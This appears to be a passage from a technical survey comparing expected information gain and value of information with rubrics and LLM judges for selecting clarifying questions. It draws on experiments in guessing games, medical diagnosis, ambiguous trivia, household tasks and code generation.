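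An extreme case shows why. Cui and colleagues gave one of 25 cat and dog breeds a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1 each. The best first question is whether the animal belongs to the heavily weighted breed. If all breeds are equally likely, this question has an EIG of only 0.24 bits, while a nearly even split has almost 1 bit. The worst-case method found this question only when the researchers added it to the candidates.

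### What a guessing game can validate

A guessing game can validate the calculation behind a score. If a program that uses the answers correctly wins more often with higher-scoring questions, the score measures useful information. Battleship provides this kind of evidence for EIG, and the reduction in redundant questions shows that wasted questions get low scores. A correlation between average gain and game length is much weaker evidence.

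Winning a guessing game doesn't show that the questions were reasonable to ask. When Cui and colleagues told models to split the objects as evenly as possible, the models asked questions such as whether the name began with a letter from A to M. This may be an excellent question for a program with a list of names, but a patient who doesn't know what disease they have can't say whether its name begins with one of those letters. The score didn't penalize such questions, so the researchers had to tell the models to avoid them in Twenty Questions.

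Guessing games also rest on the assumption that a truthful answer is the most useful one, which isn't always the case. In one of the human Battleship games, a player asked whether the orange ship was vertical. It wasn't, but the partner said yes, and the player's next shot hit the green ship. Grand and colleagues call this "benevolent lying". The reply would count as an error under an answer model, although it helped the player. Real users may likewise respond to what they think the asker is trying to achieve instead of the literal question.

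Guessing games also can't measure how much a bit of information is worth to a user. Most treat every object as equally important and every question as equally burdensome to answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because the effort, delay and risk of obtaining information can vary. In a medical case, asking how long the pain has lasted takes a few seconds, while finding out what a laparoscopy would show requires surgery.

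## Do calculated scores pick better questions than rubrics and LLM judges?

In the most direct test, Choudhury and colleagues had the same models choose questions by judgement and by calculated EIG. Choosing by calculated EIG worked much better. However, the test covers only Twenty Questions, where information is all that counts, and the judge had no rubric. Studies of rubrics have mostly tested whether an LLM judge's grades match people's, not whether rubrics pick better questions than calculated scores do.

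### The same candidates, chosen two ways

In BED-LLM, a model writes candidate questions and the asker uses the one with the highest EIG. Choudhury and colleagues also ran a variant called "Implicit Maximization", in which the model is given the candidates in a single call and picks the one it judges most informative. The rest of the method stays the same, including the check that removes targets contradicted by earlier answers, so any difference in success should come from how the question is chosen.

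An appendix describes the variant differently. In that description, the model generates several possible questions itself and outputs the best. If the experiment worked that way, poorer candidates would explain part of the gap. But the variant more likely uses sampled candidates, as the main text and the notes on run time both describe.

The tests used six models and three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and "things", which range from plants to professions and mythical creatures. The asker knew the category but not the list of targets. It had 20 questions, and it succeeded if its best guess at the end matched the target's name. On animals, GPT-4o succeeded in 70% of games when it judged the candidates and 93% when the program calculated EIG. For Mistral-Large, the rates were 53% and 95%. Every model had a higher success rate with calculated EIG on every set, by 16 to 55 percentage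 points. Each success rate has a standard error of at most 5 points, so chance can't explain the pattern.

The table averages the success rates of the six models and includes the other variants.

| How the asker chooses its question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one directly | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Reasons in writing, then writes one | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Judges which candidate is most informative | 50% | 35% | 30% |
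| Most even split of the sampled targets | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| Highest entropy of the answer | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| EIG, starting from the answer | 61% | 39% | 28% |
| EIG, keeping contradicted targets | 33% | 29% | 18% |
| EIG as in BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |

Across all three sets, choosing a question by judging the candidates succeeded in 39% of games, about the same as reasoning briefly and then asking (40%). A list of good candidates therefore helped little when a model chose from it by judgement. The study doesn't include a run with random choices from the list, which would have shown how much the judgement contributed.

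Even the "most even split" method, a crude count that assumes one fixed answer for each target, did better, succeeding in 55% of games. Using answer probabilities but scoring only the entropy of the answer raised this to 58%. Subtracting the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the target were known, which gives EIG, raised it to 71%.

EIG picks good questions only if it is calculated from a good belief, though. When the asker kept targets that contradicted earlier answers, EIG succeeded in 27% of games, fewer than when the model simply wrote a question, and did worse than the judge in 13 of 18 comparisons. Some of this loss probably comes from the final guess, which also depends on the belief. When the calculation started from the answer, EIG succeeded in 42% of games, barely more than the judge, and took about 55 times as long on a set of animal games that the judge finished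 in 45 minutes. Developers therefore can't count on BED-LLM's large advantage if they calculate EIG differently.

BED-LLM took more than three times as long as the judge. When Choudhury and colleagues extended the games to 50 questions with one model, BED-LLM stayed ahead throughout. Its lead shrank as the other methods solved the easier targets, so choosing better questions matters most when the user will answer only a few.

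All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge much better. In Battleship, choosing questions by EIG gave GPT-5 no significant benefit. The experiment also doesn't test a rubric. Both methods were used to pick the most informative question, one by estimating and the other by calculating, in a game where politeness or clear wording gives no advantage.

### Few other direct comparisons

Few studies compare a calculated score with an LLM judge on the same list of questions. The Battleship and Guess Who? experiments compared questions chosen by EIG with the model's own questions, but didn't ask a judge to choose from the same list. Deng and colleagues compare the two as training rewards. They replace their information gain reward with an LLM judge that ranks a set of clarifying questions by "quality and relevance" and scores each from 0 to 10. This comparison is useful to developers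 who want to train a model, but the result depends on how well the model learns from each reward as well as on which reward is more accurate.

No one seems to have tested EIG or VoI against a detailed rubric on the same questions with real users yet. The main evidence for rubrics and judges is therefore that they agree with people.

### Judges that agree with each other

Siro and colleagues built a judge called CrowdLLM to imitate a group of human markers. It prompts GPT-4o in three ways, as a strict, a typical and a lenient judge. Each judge marks a question from 1 to 10 on the seven qualities listed in the first section, such as clarity and usefulness, and CrowdLLM averages the marks. The questions were about ambiguous web searches and came from people and four language model set-ups.

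The three judges agreed closely, with intraclass correlations between 0.75 and 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement). But three copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the same study, judges and people compared pairs of answers from simulated and real users. When asked which answer sounded more natural, the judges mostly agreed with each other, and people agreed with each other 89% of the time, but the judges and the people agreed in only 53% of cases. For overall quality, the judges and the people agreed in 75% of cases.

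Siro and colleagues checked the grades for questions by having people rank one question from each of the five sources, using 200 questions per source. People and CrowdLLM both put the same set-up first and the human-written questions last. Two random rankings of five sources would agree on both places one time in 20. More importantly, the check compares sources, but an asker has to choose between individual questions for a particular user. A judge can correctly rate one source as better on average and still often choose the wrong question. The strict judge also disagreed with CrowdLLM about which set-up was best.

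LLM judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Siro and colleagues argue that this bias can't explain their result because people ranked the human-written questions last too. Their argument holds for the order of the sources, but the bias could still have inflated the gap in CrowdLLM's usefulness scores, which were 8.4 for the best set-up and 4.2 for the human-written questions. The generated questions had also already passed a model's filter for relevance and ability to clarify, a test much like CrowdLLM's, while the human-written ones came from an existing dataset.

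The format of the questions may explain some of the preference. About 81% of the human-written questions were yes/no questions, while 73% of those from the best set-up offered several options. A question with several options can provide more than 1 bit of information, which may be partly why people ranked such questions as more helpful, although nobody calculated the questions' EIG.

CrowdLLM's separate marks largely overlapped. Their rank correlations with overall quality were 0.90 for usefulness, 0.87 for seeking missing information and 0.85 for clarity. Good questions may be good in several ways at once, or there may be a halo effect, in which a judge's general impression influences every mark. *Autorubric* (2026), a toolkit for grading with rubrics, calls the judge separately for each criterion to reduce this effect.

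Complexity was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.08. Questions from one set-up, which listed aspects of the request before asking about them, averaged 24 words at a college reading level, while human-written questions averaged 10 words at a fifth-grade level. CrowdLLM rated the long questions as more complex but still often ranked this set-up second. Someone who relies on the overall mark would hardly notice the extra reading users would have to do.

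Questions from the best set-up mostly improved search results. Siro and colleagues added each question and a simulated reply to the original search and measured how high the first relevant document ranked. On their scale, where 1 means it always comes first, a standard keyword search scored 0.199 with questions from the best set-up and 0.141 with questions from a plain prompt. One of the other three search systems did worse on a stricter measure, the share of searches with a relevant document in first place, which fell from 62% to 57%.

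### A judge that has the complete request

In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, the judge also receives the simulated user's intent. It scored 200 invented conversations about supply chains. For example, a user might ask "What is the forecast?" without naming a product, site or date. The judge gave the asker's questions 4.48 out of 5 for relevance, 4.25 for clarity and brevity, and 4.15 for covering all the missing details. It rated 87% of the conversations as successful.

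There is little evidence that these marks are accurate. The author marked 50 of the conversations for one quality, whether the asker had covered every missing detail, and the correlation with the judge's marks was 0.87. That is good agreement, but it comes from one person, who had designed the test. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so a judge that always gave one point too many could have the same correlation. Covering the missing details is probably the easiest quality to mark, since the judge can check the conversation against the complete request. Nobody compared the judge's marks for relevance or clarity with a person's. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also asked the questions, answered them and graded the result.

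In one kind of failure, the asker wanted to know the month, the user replied "the upcoming summer month", and the asker moved on. If June, July and August are equally likely, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain, so a program that tracked a belief about the date would have given a follow-up question a high EIG. The judge could find the error because it knew that the user meant June. It wouldn't know this about a real user, but the program's belief would still include all three months.

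### Better grades without better diagnoses

One test in medicine allows a comparison between the grades questions receive and their results. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) divides the quality of a doctor's question into six attributes. The three general ones are that the question should be clear, focus on a specific information gap, and be answerable by someone without medical training. The three clinical ones are that it should be medically accurate, help to separate the possible diagnoses, and avoid wording that steers towards one of them.

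Li and colleagues took questions from an online forum where patients describe symptoms, and had a model write a better and a worse version of each question for one attribute at a time. An LLM judge then checked whether the versions differed as intended. For most attributes, it almost always agreed that the improved version was better than the worsened one, but for clarity it disagreed in 14% of these pairs. It also disagreed about clarity in more than a quarter of the pairs that included the original question. The disagreements could come from errors in the rewriting or the judging. The researchers removed the pairs on which the judge disagreed and trained small models on the rest.

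The trained models were evaluated in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o compared their questions with the untrained model's, which gave a win rate. In the second, each model questioned a simulated patient in 302 cases, and another model used the answers to choose a diagnosis. The table shows results for the smaller of the two model sizes. The two training algorithms are PPO, which trains the model on scores from a reward model, and DPO, which trains it directly on the pairs.

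| Training | Win rate with the LLM judge | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 73.5% |
| DPO, one model per attribute, then merged | 65.0% | 87.7% |
| DPO, all attributes together | 68.6% | 85.0% |
| PPO, one model per attribute, then merged | 64.8% | 86.8% |
| PPO, all attributes together | 97.3% | 84.8% |
| PPO, merged reward models | 98.0% | 84.4% |

Every form of this training beat no training on both measures, so the judge's grades carry some information about which questions are useful. But the training that reached a 98% win rate led to 10 fewer correct diagnoses across the 302 cases than the training that reached 65%. Although that difference could be chance, the much higher win rate brought no apparent benefit in diagnosis.

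Li and colleagues blame the test. Given all the information, the model that makes the diagnosis is right in 86.75% of cases, so better questions have little room to improve its accuracy. The patient records also contain only what people on the forum had asked about, so a better question may get no answer. Both explanations are plausible, and the second points to a difference between the grades. A question that the patient can't answer, whatever the diagnosis, has an EIG of zero, but the judge's six attributes don't cover what a patient knows. Zero would still be unfair to a question that real patients could answer, because the answer is missing from the simulated patient's record.

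Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the judge's grades and those of medical workers. As with CrowdLLM, the correlation is across systems, apparently only about five. One was the model with the 98% win rate, which the medical workers also preferred by a wide margin, at 86%. The others described in the paper were much closer together. One outlier can produce a correlation near 1 even if a judge can't rank the rest. The medical workers included nurses, pharmacists and physicians, but they reported their own occupations and passed only a short test. Some found the task hard and commented that none of the questions were good, or that all were acceptable.

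In one case, a man wakes up drenched in sweat. The top-ranked question was several questions in one. It asked him to describe the sensation, offered two descriptions to choose from, and then asked where on his body he sweats. It may have ranked first because it would reveal more, or because people and models both tend to rate longer questions higher. It would also score well on EIG unless a developer subtracted a penalty for the extra effort.

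Some attributes mattered more than others. When Li and colleagues left out the one about steering towards a diagnosis, correct diagnoses fell from 87.7% to 81.8%. Leaving out clarity lowered them to 85.1%. Training on the three general attributes alone gave 81.8% correct diagnoses and training on the three clinical ones alone gave 86.1%, but the two groups had similar win rates, at 62.9% and 66.1%. A general rubric for clarifying questions may therefore miss most of what matters in a specialist field, and an overall grade may not show what it missed.

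### Rubrics can drift

Research on LLM judges in other tasks gives more reasons for caution. *Rulers* (2026) lists three common faults: grades change when the prompt changes, nobody can check the reasoning behind them, and a judge's scale doesn't match the one people use. To address these, it turns the rubric into a fixed specification before grading and ties each score to evidence in the text.

*When Rubrics Backfire* describes edits to a rubric that keep its criteria and pass the usual checks but still shift the judge's preferences in a consistent direction. The edits left performance on standard tests intact but reduced accuracy by as much as 27.9% in the fields where developers wanted to use the judge. A developer who changes "is the question specific?" to "does the question ask for specific details?" would want to retest the judge on the kind of request that users make.

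### What each kind of grade leaves out

A rubric can include any quality that someone can describe, such as tact, safety or plain language. EIG includes these only through the answer model. Suppose the assistant in the lunch example asks, "You aren't allergic to nuts, are you?" If the assistant assumes that customers answer truthfully, this question has the same EIG and VoI as the neutral one. But some people agree with a leading question to be polite. If customer D says "no" half the time, the VoI falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The formula captures this drop only if the answer model predicts that the wording will change the answer. A marker who reads the question can object to the wording without estimating its effect on the answers.

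A question can be objectionable for reasons unrelated to its answer. "Which of the four are you?" had the highest EIG of the lunch questions, but people may not want to identify themselves to buy a sandwich. A developer using net value can subtract a penalty for lost privacy, but someone has to decide how large it is. A rubric can just forbid the question. Huang and colleagues found that their human annotator usually agreed with EIG about which question would narrow down the candidates more, but they warn that this isn't the same as agreement about overall quality.

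One advantage of EIG is that it gives a redundant question a score of zero, even when the redundancy follows from several earlier answers combined and isn't obvious from the text. Models often miss this kind of redundancy, and in Battleship, choosing questions by EIG removed nearly all of the redundant ones. A judge with a criterion such as "seeks missing information" has to infer the redundancy from the conversation, without a list of possibilities to check against.

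The calculation also accounts for how evenly a question divides the possibilities, whereas rubrics tend to reward specificity instead. Li and colleagues give the example that asking about a family history of breast cancer is better than asking whether anyone in the family has been sick. Suppose 5% of patients would say "yes" to the specific question and 97% to the vague one. The entropy of the answers, which is the upper limit on EIG, is then 0.29 bits for the specific question and 0.19 bits for the vague one. The specific question has the higher limit, but both are low. If 30% would say "yes" to "Does any kind of cancer run in your family?", the limit is 0.88 bits. This question is less specific but could be much more informative early in a conversation. Later, when breast cancer is a serious possibility, the specific question may be better. EIG adjusts to this as the belief changes, which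 a fixed preference for specificity can't do.

### Language models inside the calculated scores

A language model usually supplies the numbers for a calculated score, so the score may not be much more objective than a judge's opinion. BED-LLM and Yang and colleagues' CLAIM both use models to measure uncertainty and predict the user's reply. VoI also requires a rating of how good each result would be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues get these ratings from a language model too, so the model judges results instead of questions.

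The simulated user can also act as a hidden judge. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores questions by what it calls counterfactual information gain, and GPT-4o plays the user in a test about company finances. The prompt tells GPT-4o to answer only what was asked, to reply in under 20 words, and never to reveal figures. If a question is vague, GPT-4o must ask the asker to be specific, and if it is irrelevant, GPT-4o must say so. These rules prevent the simulated user from giving everything away in reply to a generic question. They also mean that GPT-4o decides which questions are vague or irrelevant, and those questions then gain little or no information. Specificity and relevance are ordinary rubric criteria, so GPT-4o's prompt builds a small rubric into the score.

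Real data can replace some of the model's guesses. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) covers searches where a user supplies a picture and describes a change to it. The hypotheses are actual images from the collection, but the model still writes the questions, such as whether the background should stay the same, and predicts how a user who wanted each image would reply. If the model can't tell two images apart, it is unlikely to write a question that separates them. It would also predict the same reply for both, so such a question would get a low score even if another model suggested it. Using separate models to write the questions and predict the replies would make this shared error less likely.

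Calculated scores avoid relying on a language model's judgement only where a program can work out the answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues' test inputs for code meet this condition. The Battleship method meets it only partly, because a language model translates the questions into code.

An LLM judge has to weigh everything in one step, while BED-LLM breaks the problem into many small predictions, such as whether Barack Obama is European. A person can check those predictions and find the one that was wrong. Random errors also tend to cancel out when the program averages over many hypotheses, but an error the model makes about all of them does not. In the Implicit Maximization test, the same model produced both the judgements and the probabilities. The 2024 models evidently had enough information to identify good questions, but a few lines of arithmetic combined it better than the models did.

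Tests of a calculated score may also depend on an LLM judge. When Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on people's taste in films, a language model rated the recommendations that followed the questions. An error in those ratings would affect the evidence for the score, even if the score were correct.

### Using EIG to choose rubric items

Researchers have also started to use information theory to improve rubrics. An LLM judge may contradict itself when it grades the same text twice. *Beyond Drift*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, attributes this to "dimension drift", in which a judge that reasons freely may focus on originality one time and on grammar the next. The proposed method generates a large pool of evaluation questions and uses EIG to select the most informative subset. The judge answers these questions each time, so its criteria stay the same. In tests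 on six benchmarks, including ones for jokes, role-playing and conversation, the method's grades were more consistent and closer to people's than those from free reasoning or a fixed questionnaire.

The reasoning is the same as for clarifying questions, except that the judge is the answerer and the text's quality is the unknown. An item that every text passes has an EIG of zero, because the verdict is known in advance. An item on which the judge's verdict is close to random also has an EIG near zero, because the verdict would stay uncertain even if the text's quality were known. EIG is highest for items whose verdicts vary between texts but are predictable once the quality is known.

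Two related methods borrow from item response theory, which examiners use to analyse test questions. In the version that *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses, the probability that a system with ability θ meets a criterion is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the criterion and a, its discrimination, is how sharply the probability rises with ability. In the standard theory, the criterion provides a²P(1 − P) units of Fisher information about the system's ability. With a = 1, a criterion that the system meets half the time provides 0.25 units, and one that it meets 95% of the time provides about 0.05. Doubling the discrimination multiplies the information by four if P stays the same. For clarifying questions, "stays on topic" would probably be of little use for comparing strong models, because nearly all of their questions would pass.

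*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses such a model to make training cheaper by having the judge check fewer criteria. Before each call to the judge, the model can estimate which remaining criterion would provide the most information. It can also give different scores to two answers that meet the same number of criteria, because criteria with higher discrimination count for more. The method works only when all the criteria measure the same underlying quality. A rubric that mixes clarity, tact and diagnostic value may not meet that condition, because a blunt question can be excellent for finding a diagnosis.

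An item can be informative without measuring the right thing, so *CalibratedRubric* limits its claim. For pass/fail criteria, it expects any gain to come from ranking them and stopping early. It tests whether a few of these criteria can separate systems, not whether the resulting grades are more valid. If an LLM judge's preference for long clarifying questions affected its verdict on every item, the items that separate long questions from short ones would look highly informative, and the method would keep them.

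## Does reducing uncertainty lead to better results for the user?

Reducing uncertainty usually helps, but an assistant that aims only at certainty tends to keep asking questions after the answers have stopped improving its work. In one experiment that used expected information gain (EIG) and value of information (VoI) in the same assistant, the two led to about equally correct answers, but VoI usually needed fewer questions. Language models played the users and graded the answers, so the finding still needs to be tested with people. EIG also worked well by itself in programming, where most information about the desired program affects whether the code is right.

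### An early ranking by usefulness

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) ranked clarifying questions by the value of their answers, using posts from three technical forums. In its example, someone wants help with a setting in Ubuntu, a version of Linux. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking the make of the wifi card is less useful because the answer is unlikely to matter. Asking whether the person runs one exact version on one type of processor is too specific, because a "no" would be little help.

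For each post, the program collected ten candidate questions: one that someone had really asked about it and nine that people had asked about similar posts. It collected the answers in the same way. Neural networks estimated the probability p(a) of each answer and the usefulness U of the post with that answer added. The program then ranked the questions by

Σₐ p(a) U(post + a)

This is VoI without the value of the unchanged post, which is the same for every question.

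The forum data didn't show which questions led to a solution, so the networks learned usefulness indirectly, by giving a high value to the question and answer that followed a post and a low value to the nine pairs borrowed from other posts. The resulting utility is more a measure of what people on the forum tend to ask than of what would solve the problem.

Ten experts then judged the candidates for 500 posts, with two experts per post. An expert had picked the program's top question as best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a similar network without the formula and 17.5% for a random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the question that someone had originally asked, the neural models no longer differed significantly. The experts rarely agreed on a single best question, but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other.

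### How REVOIR weighs asking against answering

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, uses a language model to calculate VoI. For ambiguous questions, the assistant lists five possible intents and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. It rescales these ratings to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities. It then drafts an answer and rates how well the draft would serve each intent. The value of answering now is the average of the draft's ratings, weighted by the probabilities, minus a penalty if the answer is too long.

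To estimate the value of asking, the assistant writes five candidate questions and simulates one reply to each question for each of five possible intents, or 25 replies in total. After each reply, it updates its belief about the user's intent, drafts a new answer and rates it. The assistant asks the best question if the expected rating after asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the expected rating of answering now.

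The user sets a budget for how many words they read and write, and messages within it carry no penalty. Above the budget, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. With a budget of 100 words to read and 50 to write, a 60-word reply from the user has a penalty of 0.2. The paper defines this budget per message, so most short questions would carry no penalty. But the number of questions rises with the budget, and one chart compares the budget with total words, so the experiments may have applied the budget to the whole conversation.

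If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR estimates the value of answering as

R + (1 − w)(R′ − c)

where R is the expected rating of the answer, w is the probability of the most likely intent, R′ is the expected rating after a correction, and c is the cost of the correction. The term 1 − w is a rough estimate of the chance that the user will object.

Take the earlier question about who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book, and suppose the user is equally likely to mean either film. Suppose also that a correct answer is rated 1 and a wrong one 0, and that each question or correction lowers the rating by 0.1. Answering first then has an expected rating of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, while asking first has 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The assistant should answer first, because half the time the user won't need to add anything. If the exchange ended after the answer, answering would have an expected rating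 of only 0.5, and the assistant should ask.

This formula can count the same success twice. For example, either kind of user might give a rating of 0.9 to an answer that names both actors. The formula raises that answer's value to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, although a perfect answer is worth only 1. The error is largest when the assistant is unsure of the user's intent, so it biases the assistant towards answering instead of asking. This may explain part of the reduction in questions that REVOIR achieves when users can make corrections.

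REIGN is the same assistant with EIG in place of VoI. It keeps the hypotheses, the prompts and the message costs, but instead of rating the draft answer it scores how concentrated the belief is:

1 − H / H_max

H_max is the entropy when all intents are equally likely, which is 2.32 bits for five intents. A question that reduces entropy by 1 bit therefore raises the score by 0.43. A third assistant, which uses an entropy threshold, ignores costs and asks questions until this score passes a fixed limit.

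### VoI and EIG on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the assistants on 380 cases from CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions in which each case has one intended reading. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who knew the intended reading, and it also scored the final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer.

When the assistant's answer ended the exchange, the three methods were close in correctness with GPT-5.4-mini, with a slight edge for REIGN. But REIGN and the entropy threshold asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. The paper gives more detailed results for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B:

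| Words to read / write | Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Correctness | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| 100 / 50 | REIGN | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| 200 / 100 | REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |
| 200 / 100 | REIGN | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| 400 / 200 | REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
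| 400 / 200 | REIGN | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |

These differences in correctness are small in absolute terms, but there was little room for larger ones. The same model scored 0.495 when it answered without asking questions and 0.619 when it paraphrased the reference answer. Correctness also fluctuates between budgets, so part of the difference between methods is probably noise.

With the smallest budget and final answers, both methods asked roughly two questions, and REVOIR scored only 0.011 higher. The gap in the number of questions appeared when the budget allowed more. REIGN went from 5.3 questions to 9.1 without becoming more correct. VoI therefore seems to help here mainly by determining when to stop, rather than by finding much better questions. EIG also had no clear advantage over ordinary prompting with this model. An agent that reasoned in writing before each step asked 3.8 questions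 and scored 0.541, about the same as REIGN's best score.

Letting users correct wrong answers widened the gap. REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions, down from 1.9 to 1.0 with the smallest budget and from 5.6 to 2.6 with the largest, and users made about 1.3 corrections per conversation instead. REIGN asked about as many questions as before, and users made corrections as well. With the larger budgets, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report this reduction without limiting it to those budgets, but with the smallest one REVOIR's total rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

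Real users may not notice a wrong answer. Someone who asks who voiced the snake may accept the wrong actor, whereas the simulated user had been told the intended reading.

REVOIR also performed well when the simulated user ignored one question in five with replies such as "I don't remember exactly". Its model of the user didn't account for such replies. In this test, REVOIR had the highest correctness with both Llama models when answers were final. When users could make corrections, its correctness with the smaller model was within 0.004 of REIGN's, and it asked about half as many questions.

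Results varied more between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked very few questions under any method. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it reasoned and answered immediately than with any method that involved asking questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed actors from several versions of the film. The judge didn't penalize the length, so covering every interpretation was a good substitute for asking. This may also work for real users when the answer is a one-line fact, but it would be much less practical if each interpretation required a long report.

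### How well the simulated user and the judge match people

Eight people read finished conversations and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations (81%). A simulated user that accepted every answer would have agreed with them slightly more often, because they were satisfied in 74 of the 89. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user accepted but agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users might make fewer corrections than the experiment assumes.

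The readers also compared 96 pairs of answers and rated the two answers equally good in 39 of them. In the other 57, their preference matched the judge's scores 41 times, or 72%. Over hundreds of cases, random errors of this size matter less than a consistent preference for one style of answer. The readers saw only conversations from REVOIR and the reasoning agent, so the check doesn't show whether the judge scores REIGN's answers fairly.

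### Household tasks

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text simulation in which an assistant makes breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other assistants could ask along the way. The table gives results for users whose preferences no assistant had seen in training or in examples.

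| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reasons before each step | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, belief over whole profiles, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, belief over single preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, belief over single preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
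| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

None of these assistants used EIG, so the results can't show whether VoI is better than EIG for such tasks. They are more informative about how an assistant should represent its belief about the user's preferences. With the same VoI rule and no examples, REVOIR gained 16.5 percentage points when it tracked each preference separately instead of weighing a few complete profiles. Showing it other users' profiles added 6.5 points. It then satisfied more preferences than the assistant that asked 22 questions, probably because it could infer many preferences without asking.

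The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so twenty questions would have carried a total penalty of 0.01. REVOIR still stopped after about two and satisfied 56.0% of preferences, compared with 65.5% for the assistant that knew every preference. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it may have missed questions that help only in combination, like the earlier ones about the train ticket.

### Higher stakes and dearer questions

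VoI should lead an assistant to ask more questions when a mistake is more serious. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value of Information* with two guessing games. In one, the model had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to choose among 15 diseases for a reward of 10, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients. If asking a question subtracts 0.05 from the reward, a question in the animal game is worth asking only if it raises the chance of a correct guess by more than 5 percentage points. For a diagnosis, the threshold is 0.5 points.

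In one game, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca. The VoI method stopped after eight, when the model's best guess was already right. In a medical case, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, while the VoI method asked 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. The researchers picked these two games as illustrations, so they don't show how often VoI stops at a better point.

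Dong and colleagues added two tasks. In one, the assistant had to predict which of three flights a user would choose, and in the other it had to buy a product from a shortened description. They compared VoI with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until its stated confidence passed a threshold. They didn't test EIG. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind current ones.

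By the paper's count, VoI matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison favored the alternatives, because the researchers tried several settings for each and compared VoI with the best. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.05 per question, VoI scored 9.07 on ten animal games plus one diagnosis, compared with 8.30 for always asking ten questions. Both methods diagnosed 78% of patients correctly, but VoI needed eight questions instead of ten. The other tasks were closer. VoI scored 0.25 on flights, compared with 0.22 for the best alternative, and 0.52 on shopping, where never asking did best with 0.54. When the penalty was only 0.01, a fixed limit of 20 questions for animals and 10 for diseases slightly beat VoI on the combined games, with 14.40 compared with 14.14.

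VoI's largest reported advantage was 1.36 points, for Gemini at a price of 0.05. But another table in the paper lists scores of 4.05 for VoI and 3.79 for the best alternative with the same model, games and price, a lead of 0.26.

VoI did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, while a confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, so the assistant would have done better never to ask. With accurate estimates, it wouldn't lose on average this way, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty. The model's estimates of how much its questions would help must therefore have been too high.

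The model's probabilities for the diseases were poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence didn't match how often it was right. This could lead it to overestimate the value of a question. Choosing the question with the highest estimated value makes the problem worse, since the highest of several rough estimates is often too high by chance. An overestimate leads to a few wasted questions when asking is a small burden, but it can cancel out the whole benefit of asking when the burden is large.

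### Code, where EIG comes close to VoI

In the programming experiment described earlier, Kobalczyk and colleagues compared open questions, which ask for the correct output for a chosen input, with yes/no questions about whether a proposed input-output pair was correct. The model either wrote one question or wrote five and asked the one with the highest EIG. After each answer, the researchers measured the share of the model's programs that passed hidden tests. They got the user's answers by running a correct program, so the experiment did not depend on a simulated user or an LLM judge.

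The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on 47 difficult problems from a benchmark called APPS.

| Questions answered | Yes/no, model's own | Yes/no, highest EIG | Open, model's own | Open, highest EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 35.9% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| 1 | 53.9% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Two open questions chosen by EIG led to better code than four that the model wrote without it. The three other models also gained from EIG on these problems. On HumanEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4o-mini scored about 5 points higher with EIG after two open questions. The difference had almost disappeared after four, so EIG matters most when the user will answer only a few questions.

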